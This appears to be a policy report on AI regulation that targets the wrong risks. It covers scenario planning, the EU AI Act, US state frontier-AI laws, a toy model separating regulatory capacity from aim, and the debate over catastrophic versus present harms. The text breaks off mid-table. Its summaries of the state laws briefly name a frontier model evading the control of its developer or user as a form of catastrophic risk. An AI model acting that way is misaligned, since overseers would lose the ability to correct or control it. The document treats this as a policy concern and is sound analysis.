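# Strong but misdirected AI governance: a neglected family of scenarios

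## Scenario planning, AI regulation and the outcomes in question

Misdirected AI governance is regulation of artificial intelligence that a state seriously enforces but that targets the wrong risks or benefits the wrong party. The term covers a family of scenarios, which are imagined futures that share this causal pattern but differ in their details.

A hypothetical country illustrates what such a future might look like. Its parliament has given a national AI authority 600 inspectors, a healthy budget and the power to fine. In its first three years, the authority audits every bank that scores loan applicants with AI, fines two recruitment firms whose CV-sorting software rejects older applicants, and orders a dozen unlabelled chatbots off the market. Most of this does some good. But the statute covers only AI products on sale, and the developer of the country's most capable AI system uses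 it only in-house, to speed up its own research. The latest version is good enough at virology to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. An employee copies the system and sells the copy. The authority learns of this from the newspapers, even though its inspectors have diligently and honestly carried out the inspections the statute requires.

In discussions of this kind, governance means all the ways a society steers how people build and use AI, including statutes, technical standards, treaties, government purchasing and companies' own policies. Regulation is the part of governance made up of binding rules that a public authority can enforce with penalties. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) describe it as policy that restricts activities rather than encouraging them through incentives. They give the usual reasons for regulating: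 some market transactions harm bystanders, sellers know more than buyers, and some risks threaten a whole system at once. They define regulatory failure as a rule missing its stated objectives or doing more harm than good overall.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can therefore lose this status without changing, because someone else has built a better one.

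### How scenario planning works

A forecaster attaches a probability to an outcome, such as a 30% chance that a certain kind of AI will exist by 2030. A scenario planner describes several plausible futures and asks how a given strategy would fare in each, without having to predict which one will happen.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, recommends scenario planning for AI largely because forecasting has done badly there. In a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' answers differed widely from person to person and changed with the wording of the questions. According to one analysis, predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, was more favourable, though it also found such questions harder than most. The Forecasting Research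 Institute later had subject experts and practised forecasters debate existential risks for months, and the two groups' views on AI still did not converge. Forecasting AI is hard partly because forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and transformative AI has never arrived before.

This is a reason to use scenario planning alongside forecasting rather than in place of it. If a strategy works in one scenario and fails in another, the relative likelihood of the two is worth forecasting.

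Planners begin by listing the factors that could shape the future they care about. They then look for critical uncertainties, which are factors that would make a large difference to the decision and whose outcome nobody can predict with confidence. Planners include important but predictable factors in the background of every scenario and can ignore unpredictable but trivial ones. A scenario axis is a critical uncertainty drawn as a scale between two extremes.

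A simple scenario exercise needs only one axis. The economist Anton Korinek used three points on a timing axis: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do) in about 20 years, and artificial general intelligence in about five years. More often, planners cross two axes to make a two-by-two grid with a scenario in each cell. For example, a government considering whether to station a resident inspector inside every leading AI developer might be unsure both how fast the models will improve and how many companies will be able to build them.

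| | Few leading developers | Many leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Inspectors are affordable and have time to learn each company's systems | The government has too few inspectors, but has time to train more |
| Fast progress | Inspectors sit in the right buildings, but their knowledge goes stale within months | The plan fails on both counts |

The grid is useful when the two factors interact, because considering each factor separately would miss the interaction. Convergence Analysis gives an example with the timing of general AI on one axis and the difficulty of making it safe on the other. Most people, considering each factor separately, would prefer general AI to arrive later and safety to be easy. But if safety is easy, an earlier arrival might be better, since the benefits come sooner.

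Each added axis multiplies the number of combinations to consider. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can work through the combinations by hand for at most around four to six factors. It describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield whose factors allowed 486 combinations; they gave up on most of the combinations and examined the factors nearly one by one. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios using an expert survey and a computer.

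The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used an intermediate approach and documented each step. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could change high-stakes decisions about AI, then kept the nine that seemed most causally independent of one another. They dropped public backlash because it would act mostly through other factors, such as the chances of a treaty, and job losses because they would result from how autonomous AI systems become. They treated each of the nine remaining factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded the combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten typical futures.

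The Centre's researchers admit that every stage of this process involves judgement. They left out one combination that they considered plausible (powerful models that anyone can download, with no large-scale misuse) because the version with misuse seemed more useful to policymakers. That choice is defensible, but when planners leave a factor out, it cannot distinguish any two of their finished scenarios, however much it might matter.

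### The rules in force by December 2026

This report refers repeatedly to the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for New York and Illinois, the legislative texts.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Providers and users of AI systems | Stay out of nine practices | 2 February 2025 for eight; 2 December 2026 for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
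| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Companies that supply the models | Transparency, copyright; risk assessment and mitigation for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: transparency | Providers and users of chatbots and generative AI | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026, with a grace period to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older systems |
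| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Risk controls, data quality, logging, human oversight | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus registration of large developers | 1 January 2027 |
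| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Disclosure statement and incident reports first; framework and yearly audit later | 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 |

According to the European Commission, the EU Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. The top tier is banned and includes social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. The second tier covers high-risk uses that could damage people's health, safety or rights, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, refusing loans, weighing police evidence and examining visa claims. The third tier requires only transparency, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. The last tier carries no new duties and covers the vast majority of AI in use in the EU, such as spam filters and video games.

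General-purpose models fall outside this pyramid because one model can serve thousands of uses. All their suppliers have transparency and copyright duties. If a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or very widely used, its supplier must also assess and reduce those risks.

The high-risk rules make up a large part of the Act, and they do not yet apply. Under the original text, every part of the Act would have applied by August 2027. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They explained in its preamble that the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The same regulation strengthened enforcement in other ways. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises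 general-purpose models and many of the systems that companies build on them, can now inspect the premises of those systems' operators, with police assistance if necessary. It can also impose penalties on an operator that does not comply, of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

In the United States, the states have been the first to regulate frontier AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026 (Alston & Bird). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements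 for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk). Illinois followed in July with a law that closely follows both in its definitions, thresholds and structure (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws have the same basic structure, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) illustrates. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Large frontier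 developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they protect their models from theft. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" much more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool falls outside this definition, although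 it is in the EU's high-risk tier. The two state laws do cover the situation that the invented country's inspectors missed, because they require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, by default every three months.

The laws differ mostly in their deadlines and in who checks compliance. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as The Paypers noted in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, or 24 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor may hold no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The audits and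 the Illinois duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028, though the wait for the framework duty makes little difference for a developer that already publishes one under California's law.

Both newer laws carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) for New York and the law firm Latham & Watkins for Illinois. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York is, however, hiring staff to enforce its law. Its Department of Financial Services opened registration in November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

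### Five patterns of misdirection and a side effect

Rules like these can go off target in at least five ways.

- In regulatory capture, the regulated industry steers the rules towards its own interests and away from the public's.
- In compliance theatre, companies meet the formal demands of a rule without reducing the risk that the rule names.
- With an outdated proxy, officials go on watching a measurable stand-in for danger, such as the computing power used in training, after it has stopped tracking the danger itself.
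- In a precautionary freeze, a ban or a hold on some use of AI costs more in lost benefit than it saves in averted harm.
- Under political control, a government uses AI rules to protect its own hold on power, a charge that critics often bring against China's rules on AI-generated content.

Displacement is the movement of AI development from regulated places or actors to less regulated ones. It can accompany any of the five as a side effect, and it can also follow from well-aimed rules.

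## Capacity and aim as separate properties of regulation

The inspectors in the invented country missed the pathogen because their statute didn't require them to go anywhere near it. Another 600 inspectors would have missed it too, because under the same statute they would have inspected more banks and recruitment firms. A regulator's results depend on both how much power it has over people's conduct and where it uses that power.

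Governance capacity is how far authorities can make AI developers and users do what the rules require. Governance aim is the set of risks, actors and activities that the authorities direct that capacity at. The invented country had plenty of capacity, but its aim left out in-house use of AI.

### What counts as capacity

Political scientists have a similar concept. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, start from Robert Dahl's account of power, in which A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do what B otherwise wouldn't. By this definition, if a law orders developers to publish documents that they already publish, their compliance is almost no evidence of the state's capacity. Lindvall and Teorell think that states build this power mainly from revenue, staff and information, and use it through coercion, incentives and propaganda.

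Lindvall and Teorell define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government intends. Governance capacity, as defined above, covers only the policy's effect on conduct. Suppose a ministry wants to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons and orders all developers to run a certain test. They all obey, but the test fails to pick out the dangerous models. By Lindvall and Teorell's definition, this state has low capacity. It seems more useful to say that the ministry has plenty of capacity but has ordered the wrong thing, because it needs a better test rather than more inspectors.

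Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, also separates how well a government carries out its tasks from whether the tasks are worth doing. He defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, so an authoritarian regime can be well governed. He admits that the separation is not always neat, and discusses the political scientist Bo Rothstein's point that it is odd to call a state better governed because its concentration camp guards are efficient and can't be bribed. Fukuyama replies that once ends count towards the quality of government, it is hard to know where to stop. Scoring capacity and aim separately avoids much of this difficulty, since an analyst can rate the guards as effective and still judge their task monstrous.

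Capacity also varies from task to task. Fukuyama (2004) observed in *State-Building* that many states are good at jailing journalists but can't register a business. An AI authority might be excellent at auditing CV-sorting software but employ nobody who can assess a frontier model. So capacity and aim are not completely independent, because if the authority changed its aim tomorrow, it would lose some of its capacity.

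Three other properties are easy to confuse with these two. Speed limits on roads show the differences.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How far authorities can secure compliance | Whether drivers slow down because of the police |
| Aim | Where authorities use their capacity | Which roads the police patrol |
| Stringency | How much the rules demand | A limit of 30 or 50 km/h |
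| Speed | How quickly authorities write and change rules | Three weeks or three years to change a limit |
| Legitimacy | Whether people accept the authority's right to rule | Whether drivers think the limits are fair or just a way to raise money |

These properties influence one another. Legitimacy supports capacity, and Fukuyama attributes the collapse of the Soviet political system to people no longer believing in it. Slow rule-making can leave a well-aimed rule misdirected if the technology changes in the meantime. Stringency is probably the easiest property to mistake for capacity, because a strict law looks strong even if nobody enforces it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) therefore assesses separately whether a country's policies cover serious AI risks and whether its institutions can carry them out, though it covers only what the policies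 provide on paper.

A state can also have one part of regulatory capacity without another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no safety or evaluation institute with enforcement powers, so these institutes can find that a model is dangerous but can't make anyone act on it. Of the 31 AI-specific bodies in the study, only four had enforcement powers, and one of those was only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

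### Measuring aim

To measure aim, an analyst needs an independent view of where the risks are. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 US federal AI documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors was to each of 24 AI risks. The paper's basic score rescales each rating from 1–5 to 0–1, then subtracts the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, if experts rated health care 4 out of 5 on some risk (0.75 after rescaling) and 30% of the documents on that risk mentioned health care, the score would be 0.45.

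Public administration and national security got a lot of attention. Finance and health care got less, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable.

This measures aim as written in documents, which include proposals as well as enacted rules and leave out general laws that also apply to AI. Finance and health care were heavily regulated long before AI, so older laws may cover some of the apparent gap. Hung and colleagues warn that a large gap does not prove that oversight is inadequate. A language model classified the documents, after a trial on only six that human experts had also reviewed. The method is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for concluding that a government has the wrong priorities.

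### Enforcement and breadth in Schiff's typology

In the handbook chapter *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2026) describes AI governance along five dimensions: how strong monitoring and enforcement are, how broad social concern is, how centralised authority is, how readily the rules adapt, and how far private companies lead.

Enforcement strength is similar to capacity. Schiff considers effective enforcement essential to most regulation, but notes that it is expensive and can slow innovation, in the worst case without providing the intended protection. Breadth involves a different trade-off. A targeted regime can turn its goals into metrics and software tools, but it may miss serious harms that can't be tied to a single product or technical threshold. A broad one can include well-being, inequality and the environment, but its officials will struggle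 to define compliance.

Schiff then looks at how existing regimes combine the dimensions. In aviation, a United Nations agency adopts common standards and national authorities enforce them. Monitoring is extensive and costly, though its quality varies between countries. The scope is fairly narrow, with a focus on safety and much less attention to environmental effects, working conditions or supply chains.

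Organic food is nearly the reverse. Its rules and labels cover a moderately broad set of concerns (animal welfare, human health and the environment), but enforcement is inconsistent. Private auditors do much of the checking, some of them at the request of the producers they audit, so producers can choose a favourable auditor or label. Covering more concerns would not make the labels more reliable.

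His remaining models are climate agreements, which have minimal enforcement and a mixed scope, and open-source software, which has a broad scope and no formal enforcement. The only one of the four regimes with robust enforcement is also the narrowest. Four illustrative cases can't show that strong enforcement and broad scope are incompatible, but Schiff says that his dimensions are entangled and that some combinations are more feasible than others.

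Aim includes breadth, the number of concerns a regime covers, but also which concerns those are and how much effort each receives. A narrow regime does well if it has picked the right target. Aviation regulators had an easy choice because plane crashes are conspicuous and everyone wants fewer of them. An AI regulator that copied their narrow focus would have to choose its target with much less evidence, and people dispute which AI risks are largest.

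### The argument that more governance means safer

A scale from weak to strong governance is a good guide to safety only if more governance means less harm. Written out, the argument for that has three premises:

1. The rules address large risks.
2. The side costs of enforcing them are small compared with the harm they prevent.
3. The aim does not worsen as capacity grows.

If all three are true, and if obeying the rules really does reduce the risks they name, then adding capacity reduces total harm.

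The history of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) casts doubt on the first premise. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of the agency's senior managers and staff compared the risks from 31 environmental problems. EPA's scientific advisers reviewed the results in *Reducing Risk* (1990) and concluded that the resources devoted to a problem had correlated little with the risk it posed. The agency's priorities had followed public perceptions. Opinion polls of the time showed high concern about chemical waste disposal and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming, according to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter.

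The mismatch was probably smaller than it looks. The staff compared the risks that remained after existing controls, so a programme that spent heavily and succeeded would have looked like a lot of money going to a small risk. The comparison doesn't measure how large each problem would have been without the spending.

Better evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which chose some of its inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. It estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspectors by aiming inspections at the workplaces where they would help most.

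But the study also gives a reason not to be too pessimistic about misdirection, because the randomly chosen inspections still prevented injuries. Poor aim usually means a regulator does less good than it could. A poorly aimed regulator does more harm than good only if the second premise also fails.

Carvão and colleagues list several ways that could happen. Compliance may burden small firms most and so increase market concentration. Companies may move to places with laxer rules. They may also redesign their products around the rules in ways that keep the risk but make it harder to see, which would be worse than an ordinary compliance cost because it would weaken the protection itself. The size of these effects is hard to estimate for frontier AI, since most of the relevant rules have been enforceable for less than a year or are not yet in force.

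The third premise is easy to overlook, and Schiff gives one reason to doubt it: regulators and auditors favour goals they can measure. Early AI rules emphasised clear targets such as bias audits, and audit firms and their clients then focused on the same targets and built software for them. A regulator that grows by hiring people trained on those tools may devote a rising share of its effort to bias, even if the largest risk is something else.

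### An invented example with two risks

A small model with invented numbers shows how the premises interact. A country faces two AI risks, with expected losses of 20 and 100 in a common unit of harm. Its regulator's capacity, c, runs from 0 to 1. At full capacity, a regulator that works on only one risk cuts that risk in half. Enforcement also causes 15c of harm through side effects.

Let a be the share of effort that goes to the larger risk. Total harm is then:

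H = 20 × [1 − c(1 − a)/2] + 100 × [1 − ca/2] + 15c

= 120 + c(5 − 40a)

If all the effort goes to the smaller risk, a = 0 and total harm is 120 + 5c, because each extra unit of capacity prevents 10 units of harm but causes 15. If 80% of the effort goes to the larger risk, total harm is 120 − 27c. The table shows a weak regulator and a strong one under each aim.

| | All effort on the smaller risk | 80% of effort on the larger risk |
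|---|---|---|
| Weak regulator (c = 0.2) | 121 | 114.6 |
| Strong regulator (c = 0.8) | 124 | 98.4 |

The best and worst outcomes are both in the bottom row. A scenario planner who used only a scale from weak to strong governance would put them at the same point.

More capacity reduces harm when 5 − 40a is negative, that is, when more than one-eighth of the effort goes to the larger risk. This threshold is fairly low, but it depends on the side costs. If they were below 10c, even a regulator that worked only on the smaller risk would reduce harm overall. If they were 30c, more than half the effort would have to go to the larger risk for added capacity to reduce harm.

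The third premise can also fail in the model. Suppose the weak regulator devotes 80% of its effort to the larger risk, so that total harm is 114.6, and its capacity then grows from 0.2 to 0.8. If the share of effort going to the larger risk meanwhile drops below about 29%, total harm will be higher than before the expansion, although the regulator will still be better than none.

The model leaves out a lot. Real regulators usually get diminishing returns, so they should normally spend something on smaller risks too. The model also supplies the numbers 20 and 100, which nobody could give a regulator in practice.

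### Three kinds of loss

There are three ways a misdirected regulator can leave a country worse off than it could have been, but only two of them leave it worse off than it would be with no regulator.

In the simplest case, the larger risk stays as it was. In the invented example, a strong regulator that concentrates on the smaller risk leaves the larger one at 100, when it could have cut that risk to 60. That is a serious missed opportunity, but abolishing the regulator would not lower the larger risk.

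The regulator may also draw attention away from the larger risk. Suppose AI companies had been working on the larger risk voluntarily, and they now move some of their safety researchers to compliance work on the smaller one. If that raises the larger risk from 100 to 106, total harm goes from 124 to 130. The same could happen in politics if a parliament that has just passed a long AI law feels it has dealt with AI and moves on. The EPA's advisers warned about this sort of problem, saying that using finite resources on lower-priority problems instead of more serious ones leaves society with needlessly high risks.

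Finally, the rules can create new harm, which the model represents as side costs of 12 for the strong regulator. Examples would be an enforced ban on a useful medical system or a licensing rule that protected a dominant company from competitors.

The right response depends on which loss is largest. If the largest loss comes from a neglected risk, a legislature could widen the regulator's mandate and leave its existing work alone. A wider mandate would do little about a harmful rule, which the legislature would have to rewrite or repeal.

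### Whether capable regulators learn

The best objection to treating capacity and aim as separate is that they tend to improve together. The staff and information that let a regulator enforce rules also help it discover which risks matter. A regulator with 600 inspectors should hear about a new danger sooner than one with six. If the two do improve together, a planner could use capacity as a rough measure of both.

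In the invented example, suppose the share of effort going to the larger risk always equals the regulator's capacity. When capacity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, total harm falls from 119.4 to 98.4. If regulators learned to direct more of their effort to the larger risk in this way as their capacity grew, the simple scale would work quite well.

Some definitions of good governance include learning. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) makes effectiveness depend on the capacity to observe, interpret, influence and adapt. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter* describes a shift in development policy towards a state's ability to "adopt, implement and course-correct". These abilities are valuable, but if capacity includes correcting a bad aim, then capable regulators by definition correct their aim. A planner would still need to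 know whether a particular authority with many inspectors and large fines can correct its aim.

The EPA's experience supports half of the objection. Its staff did learn about the mismatch by comparing the risks, and they wrote it down. But Congress had created the agency's programmes one law at a time, and those laws largely determined its budget. The scientific advisers could only recommend that the agency use "whatever discretion it has" to shift money towards the most serious risks. In the model, if a statute fixes the share of effort on the larger risk at 10%, whatever the staff discover, total harm increases slightly, from 120.2 to 120.8, as capacity rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

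So a regulator needs the authority to act on what it learns. Fukuyama's 2013 paper treats bureaucratic autonomy, the freedom of officials to shape goals and define tasks for themselves, as a separate dimension from capacity. A capable and autonomous regulator could correct a bad aim without waiting for a new law, but it could also abandon a good one.

Regulators also need feedback to learn. Serious workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to estimate where inspections prevent them, and OSHA could use such estimates to choose its next inspections. A regulator concerned with AI catastrophes has few or no past cases to learn from, and a year without a catastrophe may be the result of its rules or of luck.

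The objection is therefore strongest when harms are frequent and countable and the statute is flexible. Catastrophic AI risk under a detailed statute is close to the opposite case, and a regulator's capacity is a poor guide to its aim there. How often regulators change targets is a separate question.

### When one scale is enough

A single scale from weak to strong is adequate for some purposes. Fukuyama argues that judging a government by how well it executes its tasks will suffice for goals that virtually all governments share, such as education, health and public safety. A single scale also suffices when a planner compares scenarios that differ in capacity but share a reasonably good aim. In the invented example, if every plausible scenario puts at least a quarter of the effort into the larger risk, more capacity always helps, and the planner doesn't need the exact share to know this.

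One scale is also enough when capacity is very low, because aim then makes little difference to harm. At a capacity of 0.05, moving from the worse aim in the table to the better one reduces total harm by only 1.6, compared with 25.6 at a capacity of 0.8. A country with two AI officials and no power to fine anyone can reasonably worry about capacity first, though whatever aim it writes into the statute at that stage will matter much more once it has 600 officials.

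## What makes a regulatory target wrong

A critic who says a regulator has the wrong target may mean that its rules don't achieve their stated purpose. For example, a city might require checks on hiring software to reduce discrimination, but employers go on discriminating as much as before. Another critic may accept that the city's rules work but think the effort should have gone to a different risk, such as engineered pandemics. We can call the first complaint "failed purpose" and the second "disputed priority".

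Evidence can in principle show whether a rule achieves its purpose, but it can't by itself settle a dispute over which harms to prioritize. That is because the answer also depends on how much each harm matters, and because nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened.

The invented example with two risks shows how much the probabilities matter. Suppose the larger risk, with its expected loss of 100, is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 10,000. A critic who puts the chance at 0.1% gets an expected loss of only 10, half the expected loss of 20 from the other risk. On this critic's estimate, the other risk is the larger one, and the regulator accused of neglecting the larger risk is already working on it.

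### Three laws and the evidence about them

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. The city wanted to promote transparency, fairness and accountability, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city department responsible had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A statement on the audit, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025),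 says that job applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them.

This is good evidence that the law has failed in its purpose of transparency. But the cause is weak enforcement, so the problem is low capacity rather than misdirection. The law would be misdirected if the city enforced it fully and the audits still made no difference to who gets hired. To find that out, researchers would have to compare hiring at similar employers with and without audits, which is much harder than counting missing audit reports.

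The Take It Down Act, a US federal law, requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice in the *Hays Post* (2026). It is unusually easy to test whether the law achieves this purpose, because the commission could ask victims how many of their images came down on time and how many copies reappeared. Newsroom America (2026) reported that the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. The letters show some effort at enforcement but not how victims fared.

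Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology, which people use to undress others in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban. On the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional, though he thinks people should shun such apps. He objects that the ban would also catch lawful activity, not that legislators chose the wrong priority. If a court agrees with him, the ban may protect nobody.

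It is much harder to test whether a rule against catastrophic misuse, such as California's SB 53, achieves its purpose, because a year without a catastrophe may be luck. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 272 experts that Hung and colleagues used for their sector ratings. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if governments and companies take no further measures. They put the chance at 12% if pragmatic, cost-effective measures are taken. By these estimates, a period without a catastrophe is likely in either case, so it would be weak evidence that a rule had worked.

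Suppose a set of rules has that effect and five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this outcome was 79% without the rules and 88% with them, so an observer who began 50% confident that the rules worked should end up about 53% confident.

Officials therefore have to check intermediate steps, such as whether developers run the tests that their safety frameworks describe and whether those tests identify the dangerous models. They could also learn from smaller incidents, which should be more frequent than catastrophes. But a critic with a list of employers and a few months to work can find that a bias-audit law is failing, whereas a useless rule against catastrophe may appear to work for years. So a larger number of documented failures among rules on present harms would not show that those rules are worse.

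### The rival accusations

Many people who worry most about catastrophic risks think regulators have focused on other problems. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) complain that existing initiatives "focus piecemeal on discrete AI-related risks" such as consumer safety, discrimination and privacy, and leave out human extinction. They concede that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious and irreversible harm. They conclude that international law already obliges states to act.

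Druzin and colleagues' description of the rules is now out of date, because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover models that evade human control. These laws mostly require disclosure and reporting, though, so Druzin and colleagues could fairly reply that the gap has narrowed but not closed.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues more generally that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. One objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price grants that this worry is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities claimed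 for AI are far from tiny.

The opposing accusation is that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from people whom AI has already harmed. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". (Whether companies stress catastrophe for that reason is a question about regulatory capture.) *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related claim by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

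This camp's best point is that the injuries it cites have already happened, so nobody has to estimate them. A faulty tool has rejected a job applicant, and a teenager's classmates have made a deepfake of her. Price's principle shows that catastrophe deserves some attention even if it is unlikely, but it doesn't show how much, or that people already harmed should wait.

A third group thinks that both camps encourage needless control. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The order also told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). This group reasons that rules impose burdens whichever risk they address, and that the other camps tend to underestimate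 those burdens. On this view, a rule is not worth having if its burdens outweigh the harm it prevents, whether that harm is bias or bioweapons.

But this group has priorities too. Under the same order, federal officials should leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety. The Trump administration has also restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national security grounds, as Babwah Brennen notes.

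### Whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention

The diversion claim is older than the current debate. Experts interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence may distract from pressing current issues. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Talk of existential risk would have to cause something, such as more investment or more prominence for technology executives, and that effect would have to draw effort away from present harms. The paper questions the first step, because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the extra investment and the extra worry. It accepts that some distraction could occur if people talk only about future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

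In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk from AI makes the public less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years and how large the impact would be.

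The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of AI's immediate harms. If the headlines had diverted attention from those harms, the changes should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
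|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

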